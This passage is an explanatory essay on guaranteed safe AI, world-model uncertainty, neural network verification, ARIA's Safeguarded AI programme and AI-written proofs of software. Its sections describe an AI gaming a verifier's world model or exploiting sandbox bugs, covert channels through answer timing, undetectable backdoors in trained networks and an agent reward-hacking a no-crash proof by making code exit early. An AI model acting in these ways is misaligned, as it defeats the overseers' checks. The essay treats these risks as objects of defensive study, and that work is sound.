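Let ε be one in a million, δ one in 100,000 and T 10,000 steps, which is less than three hours for a system that acts once a second. The upper bound on the probability of real harm is then 0.000001 + 0.1, or about 10 percent. A perfect proof that harm is impossible in the model would lower this bound by only 0.000001. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, which is about 90.5 percent with these numbers.

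The real danger may be much smaller than the formula allows. Suppose the cart's wheels slip three cells once in every 100,000 steps, and the model leaves slips out. The cart takes at most eight steps, so the formula allows a probability of harm of 8 in 100,000. The true figure is about 1 in 100,000, since only a slip from cell 7 is harmful. But someone who knows δ and not which errors are harmless can't rely on the smaller number.

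Such a small δ is also hard to establish. To bring the limit down from 10 percent to two in a million, δ would have to be one in ten billion. By a standard statistical rule, being 95 percent confident that a particular kind of error is that rare takes about 30 billion independent observations in which it never occurs. These observations would have to resemble the situations in which the AI will act. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may favour the situations in which the model underestimates the danger, much as a robot exploits the errors in a proxy reward.

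*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With T at 100 instead of 10,000, the model's share of the limit falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. But a hundred such periods in a row contain the same 10,000 steps, and the model's shares add up to the same 10 percent. Renewing approval therefore helps only if somebody uses the breaks to compare the model with what happened and correct it.

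### Models that allow for their own errors

The best way to deal with δ is to build the uncertainty into the model, as in the repaired proof for the cart with slipping wheels. The formal definition therefore lets a world model return a set of probability distributions, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set. If the set always contains the true distribution, the guarantee also holds in reality, with no Tδ to add.

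Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way because human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand. For example, the world model of a self-driving car could include only the assumption that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the car stays away from every point she could reach in time, it won't hit her whatever she decides to do, so the model doesn't need to describe her psychology.

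The guarantee still doesn't cover a sprinter, who moves much faster than 3 metres per second. Raising the limit to 13 metres per second would cover even the fastest sprinters, but on a busy street the area that pedestrians could reach might then include the whole road, and the only provably safe policy would be to stay parked. The disagreement about guaranteed safe AI is largely about whether models of important problems can be broad enough to include the truth but narrow enough to permit useful action.

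Bengio has proposed a different way to represent uncertainty, which is to consider many theories of the world at once. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability, which is how likely the theory is given the data. Suppose a gatekeeper considers three theories about a proposed action:

- Theory A has a probability of 90 percent, and gives harm a one-in-a-million chance.
- Theory B has a probability of 9 percent, and gives harm a chance of one in 10,000.
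- Theory C has a probability of 1 percent, and gives harm a 50 percent chance.

A gatekeeper that used only the most probable theory would approve the action. The weighted average of the three predictions is about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from theory C, so a gatekeeper that used the average would probably reject the action.

The true probability of harm is also at most the average divided by *w*, the posterior probability of the true theory. This is because the true theory contributes *w* times the true probability of harm to the average, and the other theories can't contribute less than zero. For example, if the average is one in a million and *w* is at least 1 percent, the true probability of harm is at most one in 10,000.

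This only works if the true theory, or one that gives at least as high a probability of harm, is on the list and has a reasonable share of the probability. Exact Bayesian calculations are also usually impractical for rich sets of theories. Bengio's approach trains a large neural network to approximate the posterior distribution and sample theories from it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to converge to the correct distribution with more computing power, but that wouldn't limit the error in the network a gatekeeper uses today. If the network has missed theory C entirely, the average will look reassuring.

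### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues in an essay that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which carried a rover to Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

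Dickson argues against stronger guarantees, first because physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules from which a computer could deduce what will happen. The most serious threats also involve human bodies and minds, which are far too complex for current simulations. In 2022 a leading simulation of one unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A precise forecast would also require detailed data about the starting conditions, and nobody can measure a living person in that much detail. Finally, a chatbot's developer can't know who will see an answer or what they will do with it.

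Omohundro replied that every branch of engineering already simplifies the world. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended, and bridge builders have similar rules. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

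This is a fair answer to the demand for complete physics, but the rules for bridges assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand. An AI trying to make the bridge collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails, and proving compliance would not reveal the flaw. Engineers also reduced the failure rate with better models, not with machine-checked proofs.

Ammann makes the good point in reply that only a precise forecast needs complete data on starting conditions. A model can allow a machine to start at any temperature between 10 and 30 degrees and still support a proof that the machine never exceeds 50. This works if the range of possible temperatures stays small. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow until the model allows almost anything, and Ammann acknowledges that the approach is not suited to such domains.

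Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, made a more general objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He told supporters of the three-part architecture that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and working out whether each is a real problem.

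Moving the problem from the AI to the world model is progress if the model is easier to check. For the cart, testing whether the motor moves it one cell at a time is much easier than foreseeing everything an untrusted AI might try. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal judgement that a system seems safe. But an explicit assumption may still be false, and a guarantee that gives a very small probability of harm may make people less inclined to check the assumptions behind it.

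Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge may be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier needs a bound that holds for every plan it approves.

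Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and declined to be a co-author. In a comment on Ammann's response, he complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when discussing importance. He called the work so far "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old.

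The complaint about feasibility and importance seems largely right, although Ammann's claims are more modest than some of those he criticises. She doesn't present the approach as a solution to every risk from AI. She aims it at systems that could help people cause large-scale harm, manipulate those who talk to them, or copy themselves onto other computers, but could not discover new laws of physics by computation alone. She proposes containing such a system and using only the outputs that a gatekeeper can verify. This would avoid the dangers of a manipulative chatbot because no chatbot would be offered.

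It remains unclear how much useful work can pass through the gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified programs will generally not be neural networks, although neural networks may help to write them. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs can compete with machine learning at the things it does best. He also thinks that a policy of building only AI tools without their own goals would be unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that this is why the infrastructure that agents act on needs gatekeepers.

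They also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson accepts that AI will speed up the search for proofs, but he thinks modelling and specification are harder, and that an AI able to do that work would already be dangerous. Ammann expects narrow AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples, while human experts audit the result. Her position is plausible for engineering models that experts already know how to write, but experts don't have a model of human behaviour that an assistant could help them formalise.

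### Controllers, conversations and DNA

Guaranteed safe AI is best suited to controllers for well-understood machines, because the relevant physics is known, sensors can measure the variables in the specification, and engineers can often identify a safe fallback. Ammann also considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains.

She describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the machine and a simple baseline controller stands by as a fallback. Before each step, the verifier checks only whether the baseline controller could still bring the machine back to safety afterwards. If not, the baseline controller takes over. For the cart, the baseline controller could always keep it in place. The verifier doesn't have to predict what the advanced controller will do over thousands of steps, but it still needs a correct model of the next few steps and of the fallback.

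A runtime monitor can add further protection by comparing the machine's actual behaviour with the model's predictions and switching to the fallback when they differ. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor checks that condition, so Hatfield-Dodds, who likes the idea, is unfair to remark that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the monitor detects an error only after it has happened. If a wheel slips and carries the cart straight from cell 7 to cell 10, the alarm comes too late. The fallback must also suit the situation, since a self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway.

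Conversation is close to the opposite case, because whether an answer harms someone depends on who reads it, what they already believe and what they do next. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. But she proposes a way to limit how much a contained AI could influence people through its solutions to formal problems. If the verifier requires a proof that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer, so it controls at most one bit of information.

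Another commenter based a rule on this by making an assumption about human psychology, that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than some number N of bits. People would stop using the AI after N answers. But nobody knows a safe value for N, and a thousand such answers can encode a short message. An AI might also communicate through how long it takes to answer, which the bit count leaves out. Most questions people ask a chatbot also don't have a single provably correct answer.

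The two sides have misunderstood each other most often about biology. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to propose that DNA synthesisers should prove each sequence safe for humans, which he said would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others.

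The critics' reading was reasonable. *Provably safe systems* envisages design software that produces only molecules that are provably safe for humans, and one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, is a system that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit. The permitted list is far more practical, but the theorem would be weaker, showing only that the machine makes no unlisted sequences. The board's judgement that the listed sequences are harmless, alone and in combination, would become part of the trusted base. The machine would also have to resist tampering.

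Ammann defends a version in between. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it's enough to examine each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to show that no pair would let the virus enter. This would require modelling only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, not a whole human body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which also need to enter cells, but it could be sound.

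It shows how a cautious approximation can make an apparently impossible problem smaller. But it requires reliable predictions about a very large number of protein interactions, and Ammann says her wider plan is too hard for current technology. The definition also covers only part of the intended concept. A virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy crops, and a modified bacterium, which isn't a virus, can poison people with a toxin.

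### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It grew out of a research area that Dalrymple (2023) outlined for the agency in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. ARIA (2025) described the aim as a proof of concept for "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's three parts were mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce the models and proofs, and applications in areas such as energy grids and supply chains.

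The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) reported that Dalrymple had stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main funding closed. He had come to think that the agency would probably not have selected any team, because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning part to the mathematical tools.

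ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that fast progress had refuted the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Open availability weakens the original plan considerably, because a gatekeeper does not protect against someone who downloads an AI and runs it without one.

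Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. Her new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that comes with proofs of its security. A funding call for some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for others to attack them, closed in July 2026.

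World models of software are also comparatively easy to trust, because a programming language can have exact rules. ARIA gives different reasons for choosing software, mainly the growing threat from AI-assisted hacking and how quickly researchers can learn whether their methods work.

The results for physical systems are still preliminary. SAILS, a team highlighted on the programme page, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses for AI, which it is now working with companies to build and test. This is useful groundwork, but not yet the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, in which an advanced AI controls something important under a proven limit on harm. Such demonstrations are still a goal in the 2026 thesis.

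In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research and placed Mathematics for Safe AI within a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The agency says the change affected no active funding and the original remit continues in full. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

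## Proofs about neural networks

Gatekeepers restrict what an AI system can do without anyone having to understand the system. Researchers also try to prove things about the neural network inside it. A trained network is a very long formula with fixed numbers, called parameters or weights. Computing its output always takes a set number of steps, so the halting problem is no obstacle to these proofs. In a simple network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

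Most of these proofs show that a network's output stays within certain bounds for every input in a small region. The usual property is local robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a small colour photo as a cat. The photo consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, and a verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same when each value changes by up to 1. Each value has about three possibilities, so there are more than 10^1,400 possible images, and testing could cover only a tiny share of them.

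### A network with two units

Suppose a network outputs relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1. At least one term is always 0, and the output is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to establish this bound by calculation.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can have. Here relu(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does relu(−*x*), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but higher than necessary, because the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same *x* and so can't both be 1.

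Splitting the region at *x* = 0 solves the problem:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, relu(−*x*) is 0 and relu(*x*) is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, relu(*x*) is 0 and relu(−*x*) is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1.

The split settles whether each unit's input is positive or negative. Once every unit is settled, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. But each undecided unit can have a positive or negative input, so *n* of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or 1,024 for ten units.

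No known algorithm always avoids this growth, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Represent each yes-or-no variable by an input *x* between 0 and 1. The formula *x* − relu(2*x* − 1) is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to equal 0 forces *x* to be a definite yes or no. The rest of the network checks the puzzle's rules, so some input passes every check exactly when the puzzle has a solution. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

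Both complete and incomplete verifiers can be sound. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has an answer, which may take far too long, while an incomplete one stops early and sometimes returns "unknown".

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017 and tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Each network has 300 units and takes as input five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn, and recommends the one with the lowest score. One property they checked was that "no conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

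Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail, so many units never need splitting.

Katz and colleagues' results were a milestone, but the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In that competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a time limit of under two minutes for each.

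### Following straight lines through the network

Most of this progress came from better ways to calculate bounds. The CROWN method bounds each undecided unit's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network as formulas in the original input. For *x* between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and relu(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When CROWN adds these formulas, *x* cancels and leaves an upper bound of exactly 1, so it proves the bound for the two-unit network without splitting anything.

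Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough to prove a property. On the same range, relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. A refinement called α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound, reduces it to 0.75. Splitting the range at *x* = 0 gives the exact bound. Below 0, both terms are 0. Above 0, relu(*x*) equals *x* and relu(*x* − 0.5) is at least *x* − 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.5. This completes the proof without splitting the upper half by the sign of *x* − 0.5. Good bounds can thus rule out many of the 2ⁿ cases at once.

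Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. It is the core method of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition and processes thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

Loose bounds get much looser with depth, because each layer starts from the exaggerated ranges of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing CROWN with interval arithmetic in some intermediate steps. The change moved one of the output bounds by about 6 in a handwritten-digit classifier with four layers of 256 units, and by about 790 in a similar network with six layers. The bounds were still valid, but a range that wide rarely proves anything.

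### Randomised smoothing

A different method needs no access to the weights. Someone makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this vote is robust, whatever network produces the labels. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and *p* is more than one half, no change to the image smaller than this radius can alter the result:

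radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values.

A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The winning label can therefore lose only a limited share of the votes, even if the network is designed to exploit the difference. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, because it takes a shift of 2.33 standard deviations to reduce the label's share of the votes from 99 percent to 50 percent.

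Since nobody can try every noisy copy, *p* is an estimate. If 688 random copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9 percent confident that *p* is at least 0.99. The certificate is therefore statistical, and it covers the vote, not the original network's answer to a single image.

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks than branch and bound does, because it only requires running them. However, the same radius allows a smaller change per value in a larger image. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of the cat photo moves each value by about 2.7 steps out of 255, but spread over the 150,528 values of a standard image for a large classifier, it moves each by less than half a step.

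### How far the 2026 verifiers got

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered the competition in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (about 94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on six groups of problems.

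| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on the scores for each piece of advice | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class for everything in a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 18 of 18 |
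| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | Not stated | Same label after small pixel changes | 38 of 60 |

The solve rates depend heavily on how people chose the problems. For the transformers and CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that a simple method could verify. They also discarded transformer problems for which they could find a counterexample. For the classifiers trained to be verifiable, three in ten problems were ones that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

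A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 problem, because a small enough input region leaves few units undecided even in a huge network. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because straight lines approximate two of their operations less well than they approximate ReLU. Their attention mechanism multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains, and it also uses a function called softmax.

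The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and had been simplified by their designers to make verification easier. These models label about 60 percent of photos correctly in a test with ten categories. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 million times as many as they have. Memory is also a limit, because the usual tools must fit the weights and the coefficients of all the lines on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split this data between two processors and cut peak memory use on each by between a third and a half, which is useful but far too little to make up for the difference in size.

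Networks trained to be verifiable are easier to verify but less accurate. One of the competition's networks labels 83.5 percent of test photos correctly, and for 66.0 percent of the photos it provably keeps the right label under changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90 percent of the same photos correctly, but without the guarantee.

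For language models, the size of the region is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every prompt to prove that a property holds for all of them. It therefore recommends regions with a structure the verifier can use, such as all strings that fit a grammar. A verifier that reads the model's weights may not need to try every prompt, but nobody has one that works for a large language model and all prompts.

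### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a network compute. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses it to shorten proofs about small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running the network on all of them and counting the correct answers would be a valid but very long proof of its accuracy.

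Suppose an investigator discovers that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and calculate the most that the other numbers could interfere. This takes far less computation than trying every list, but the accuracy it proves is lower than the true accuracy because the program uses worst-case values for whatever it doesn't calculate exactly.

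The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy over a whole set of inputs, such as "right on at least 90 percent of lists". Unlike a robustness proof, it doesn't identify the inputs on which the network is right. It would also be a weak guarantee for a system that must never fail, since a catastrophic answer counts the same as any other error.

The method can also test explanations of networks. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound and a shorter proof. If a plausible explanation doesn't support a good bound, it is probably missing something. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied this test to networks that had learned an operation from group theory, and could not get a useful bound from earlier explanations of such networks.

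The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Every explanation of a network leaves out small effects that seem to have no pattern. Suppose there are 100 of them, each of which can push the output up or down by 0.1. A proof must allow for the case where they all push the same way, for a total of 10. If their directions were random and independent, the total would typically be about 1. The worst-case total grows with every layer, until the bound is too loose to be useful.

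The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to formalize the reasoning behind the coin-flip estimate. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described heuristic arguments, in which one assumes that quantities are independent until somebody points out a connection between them. In the example, the estimate would be 1. If somebody then showed that the 100 effects tend to line up on certain inputs, the estimate would rise for those inputs.

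Mathematicians use heuristic arguments about primes, often with great success, but a later argument can overturn the conclusion, which can't happen to a valid proof. A heuristic argument therefore gives a best estimate based on the structure people have noticed so far. Gross and colleagues suggest typical-case guarantees of this kind as a possible way around structureless errors. This seems reasonable for errors that nobody designed, but it is riskier if an adversary, or the AI itself, has arranged for the errors to line up on a particular input.

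### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In exact arithmetic both orders give 1, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't account for the difference, even though a network can behave quite differently depending on which order the computer uses.

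Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to refute verifiers' claims. For an ordinary trained network, they found images that a complete verifier had certified as robust even though the network misclassified an image within the permitted region. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives false results. Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed a network with a hidden switch. Rounding errors kept the verifier from detecting the switch, so it missed a backdoor that could change the network's behaviour. They found that tiny random changes to the weights defeat this trick, but expected others to exist.

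A verifier can avoid the problem by widening its bounds to allow for every possible rounding error. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. To deal with rounding, the organisers in earlier years accepted counterexamples that missed a problem's conditions by a tiny amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026, only a counterexample that met the original conditions exactly could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program that judges counterexamples also rounds.

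Ordinary bugs are at least as common. The organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT and one for the winner. Agate's author traced many of its errors to a last-minute bug. A false "proved" is hard to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on other tools to find a counterexample. SobolBox got credit for 204 proofs, though its developer states that its method for concluding "proved" is unsound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. That may be a real advance, but the score isn't enough to show it, because a program that always answered "proved" would have scored the same.

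Some of the problems have known answers or hidden counterexamples, to expose such mistakes. The organisers plan eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. People would then not have to trust the verifier itself, which matters more as AI systems write verifiers. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second and had no recorded errors.

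### Backdoors that no one can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest company that trains networks for customers could plant an undetectable backdoor. In one construction, the company adds a part that checks whether the least significant digits of an input contain a valid digital signature for the rest of it. If they do, the network gives the answer the company wants. The company has the secret key, so it can add a valid signature to any input with a change too small to notice. Someone who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. With a signature scheme like Rabin's, forging one is as hard as factoring a large number.

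A customer who could read the weights might notice the extra part, so for some simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues designed a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company follows the training procedure but picks its supposedly random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

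Undetectable backdoors limit what a fast verifier can certify. Suppose a backdoored network gives a wrong answer to a slightly altered version of every input. A sound verifier will never certify it as robust. If a fast, sound verifier regularly certified clean networks of the same kind, its results would distinguish them from backdoored ones, and the backdoor would be detectable. So no fast, sound verifier can regularly certify the clean networks, even if they are robust.

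The result concerns a malicious trainer and doesn't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. The proof that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who inspects the weights covers models much simpler than today's language models. Randomised smoothing offers some protection, because its theorem holds for every network, including a backdoored one. If the change that triggers the backdoor is smaller than the certified radius, it can't alter the vote.

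### The same image, and an honest answer

The region in a robustness proof is meant to contain images that look the same to a person. Shifting the cat photo one pixel to the left leaves it looking the same, but may change a value at the edge of a dark shape from 0 to 255, which puts the shifted photo far outside the region. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, criticises such definitions as narrow and artificial, since real disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. A region large enough to include all of these changes would also include images that a person would label differently.

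Some researchers start from a physical change instead. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves inside a room. This is much closer to what a robot's designer wants to know, but the movements are tiny, about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. In another set, a second neural network generates distorted images of handwritten digits, and the verifier proves that the classifier labels them all correctly. The guarantee then depends on how well the generator models real distortions.

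The gap is wider for language. The competition's sentence classifiers take as input a list of 30 numbers that another network computes from each sentence. To define "the same meaning", the designers generated variants of each sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. They then drew the smallest box containing the variants' lists of numbers. A paraphrase that this process missed may lie outside the box, and many points inside it may correspond to no sentence. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a list of numbers, and possibly no sentence produces it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how much the choice of region can affect the result. In a small language model, a region shaped by paraphrases could distinguish two attention heads (parts that control which words the model takes into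 account), but the usual uniform region around an input could not.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed at a conference that year, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation (whether it is the right system). The tools in this field only do verification. For ACAS Xu, an aviation expert can read the formal property and judge whether it is what pilots need. *Science of Safe AI* notes that properties involving meaning usually have no such formula, and that safety has no single concise definition.

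A formula for honesty, for example "the model never asserts what it believes to be false", would have to define belief in terms of the numbers inside the network and assertion in terms of the text it produces. Neither has an accepted definition of this kind. Developers could instead train a second network to score answers for honesty, and try to prove that the score always stays above some threshold. But the theorem would only be about the score, so a dishonest answer that the second network wrongly scored above the threshold would satisfy it. Harm is even harder to define, because the definition would also have to take the reader into account.

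## Verified software and errors in its specifications

Formal verification is much more advanced for ordinary programs than for neural networks. Programmers build software from parts with known purposes, so a verifier can often prove something about each part and combine the results. This work matters for AI safety because gatekeepers and sandboxes are ordinary software, and a capable AI could exploit their bugs.

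seL4 is one of the two best-known pieces of verified software, both the work of human experts. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about two person-years to build the kernel and 20 to verify it. The proof leaves out some physical effects, such as the timing differences that Spectre attacks exploit.

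CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that its translation preserves the behaviour of C programs. The proof took about six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers on random programs in 2011, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

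### No crashes in 123 libraries

AI has recently made such proofs much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that starts from existing tests. Many open-source libraries use fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A small test program called a fuzz harness passes each input to the library. Lim and colleagues' account of the method has four steps:

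1. A compiler turns the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory incorrectly.
2. Other software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem automatically. The theorem is that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB.
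3. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a proof in a language called Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

A ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, too many for any fuzzer to try. The proofs cover every input up to the limit for 239 entry points (the functions where the tests begin) in 123 libraries. Claude also found hundreds of bugs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, triggering one of them, in an image decoder, took an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

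*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totalling 180 million lines. People don't have to read the proofs, but they do have to check the patches to the programs, because an agent rewarded for proving that a program never crashes could rewrite it to exit immediately. This is a familiar problem with proxy rewards. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for auditing.

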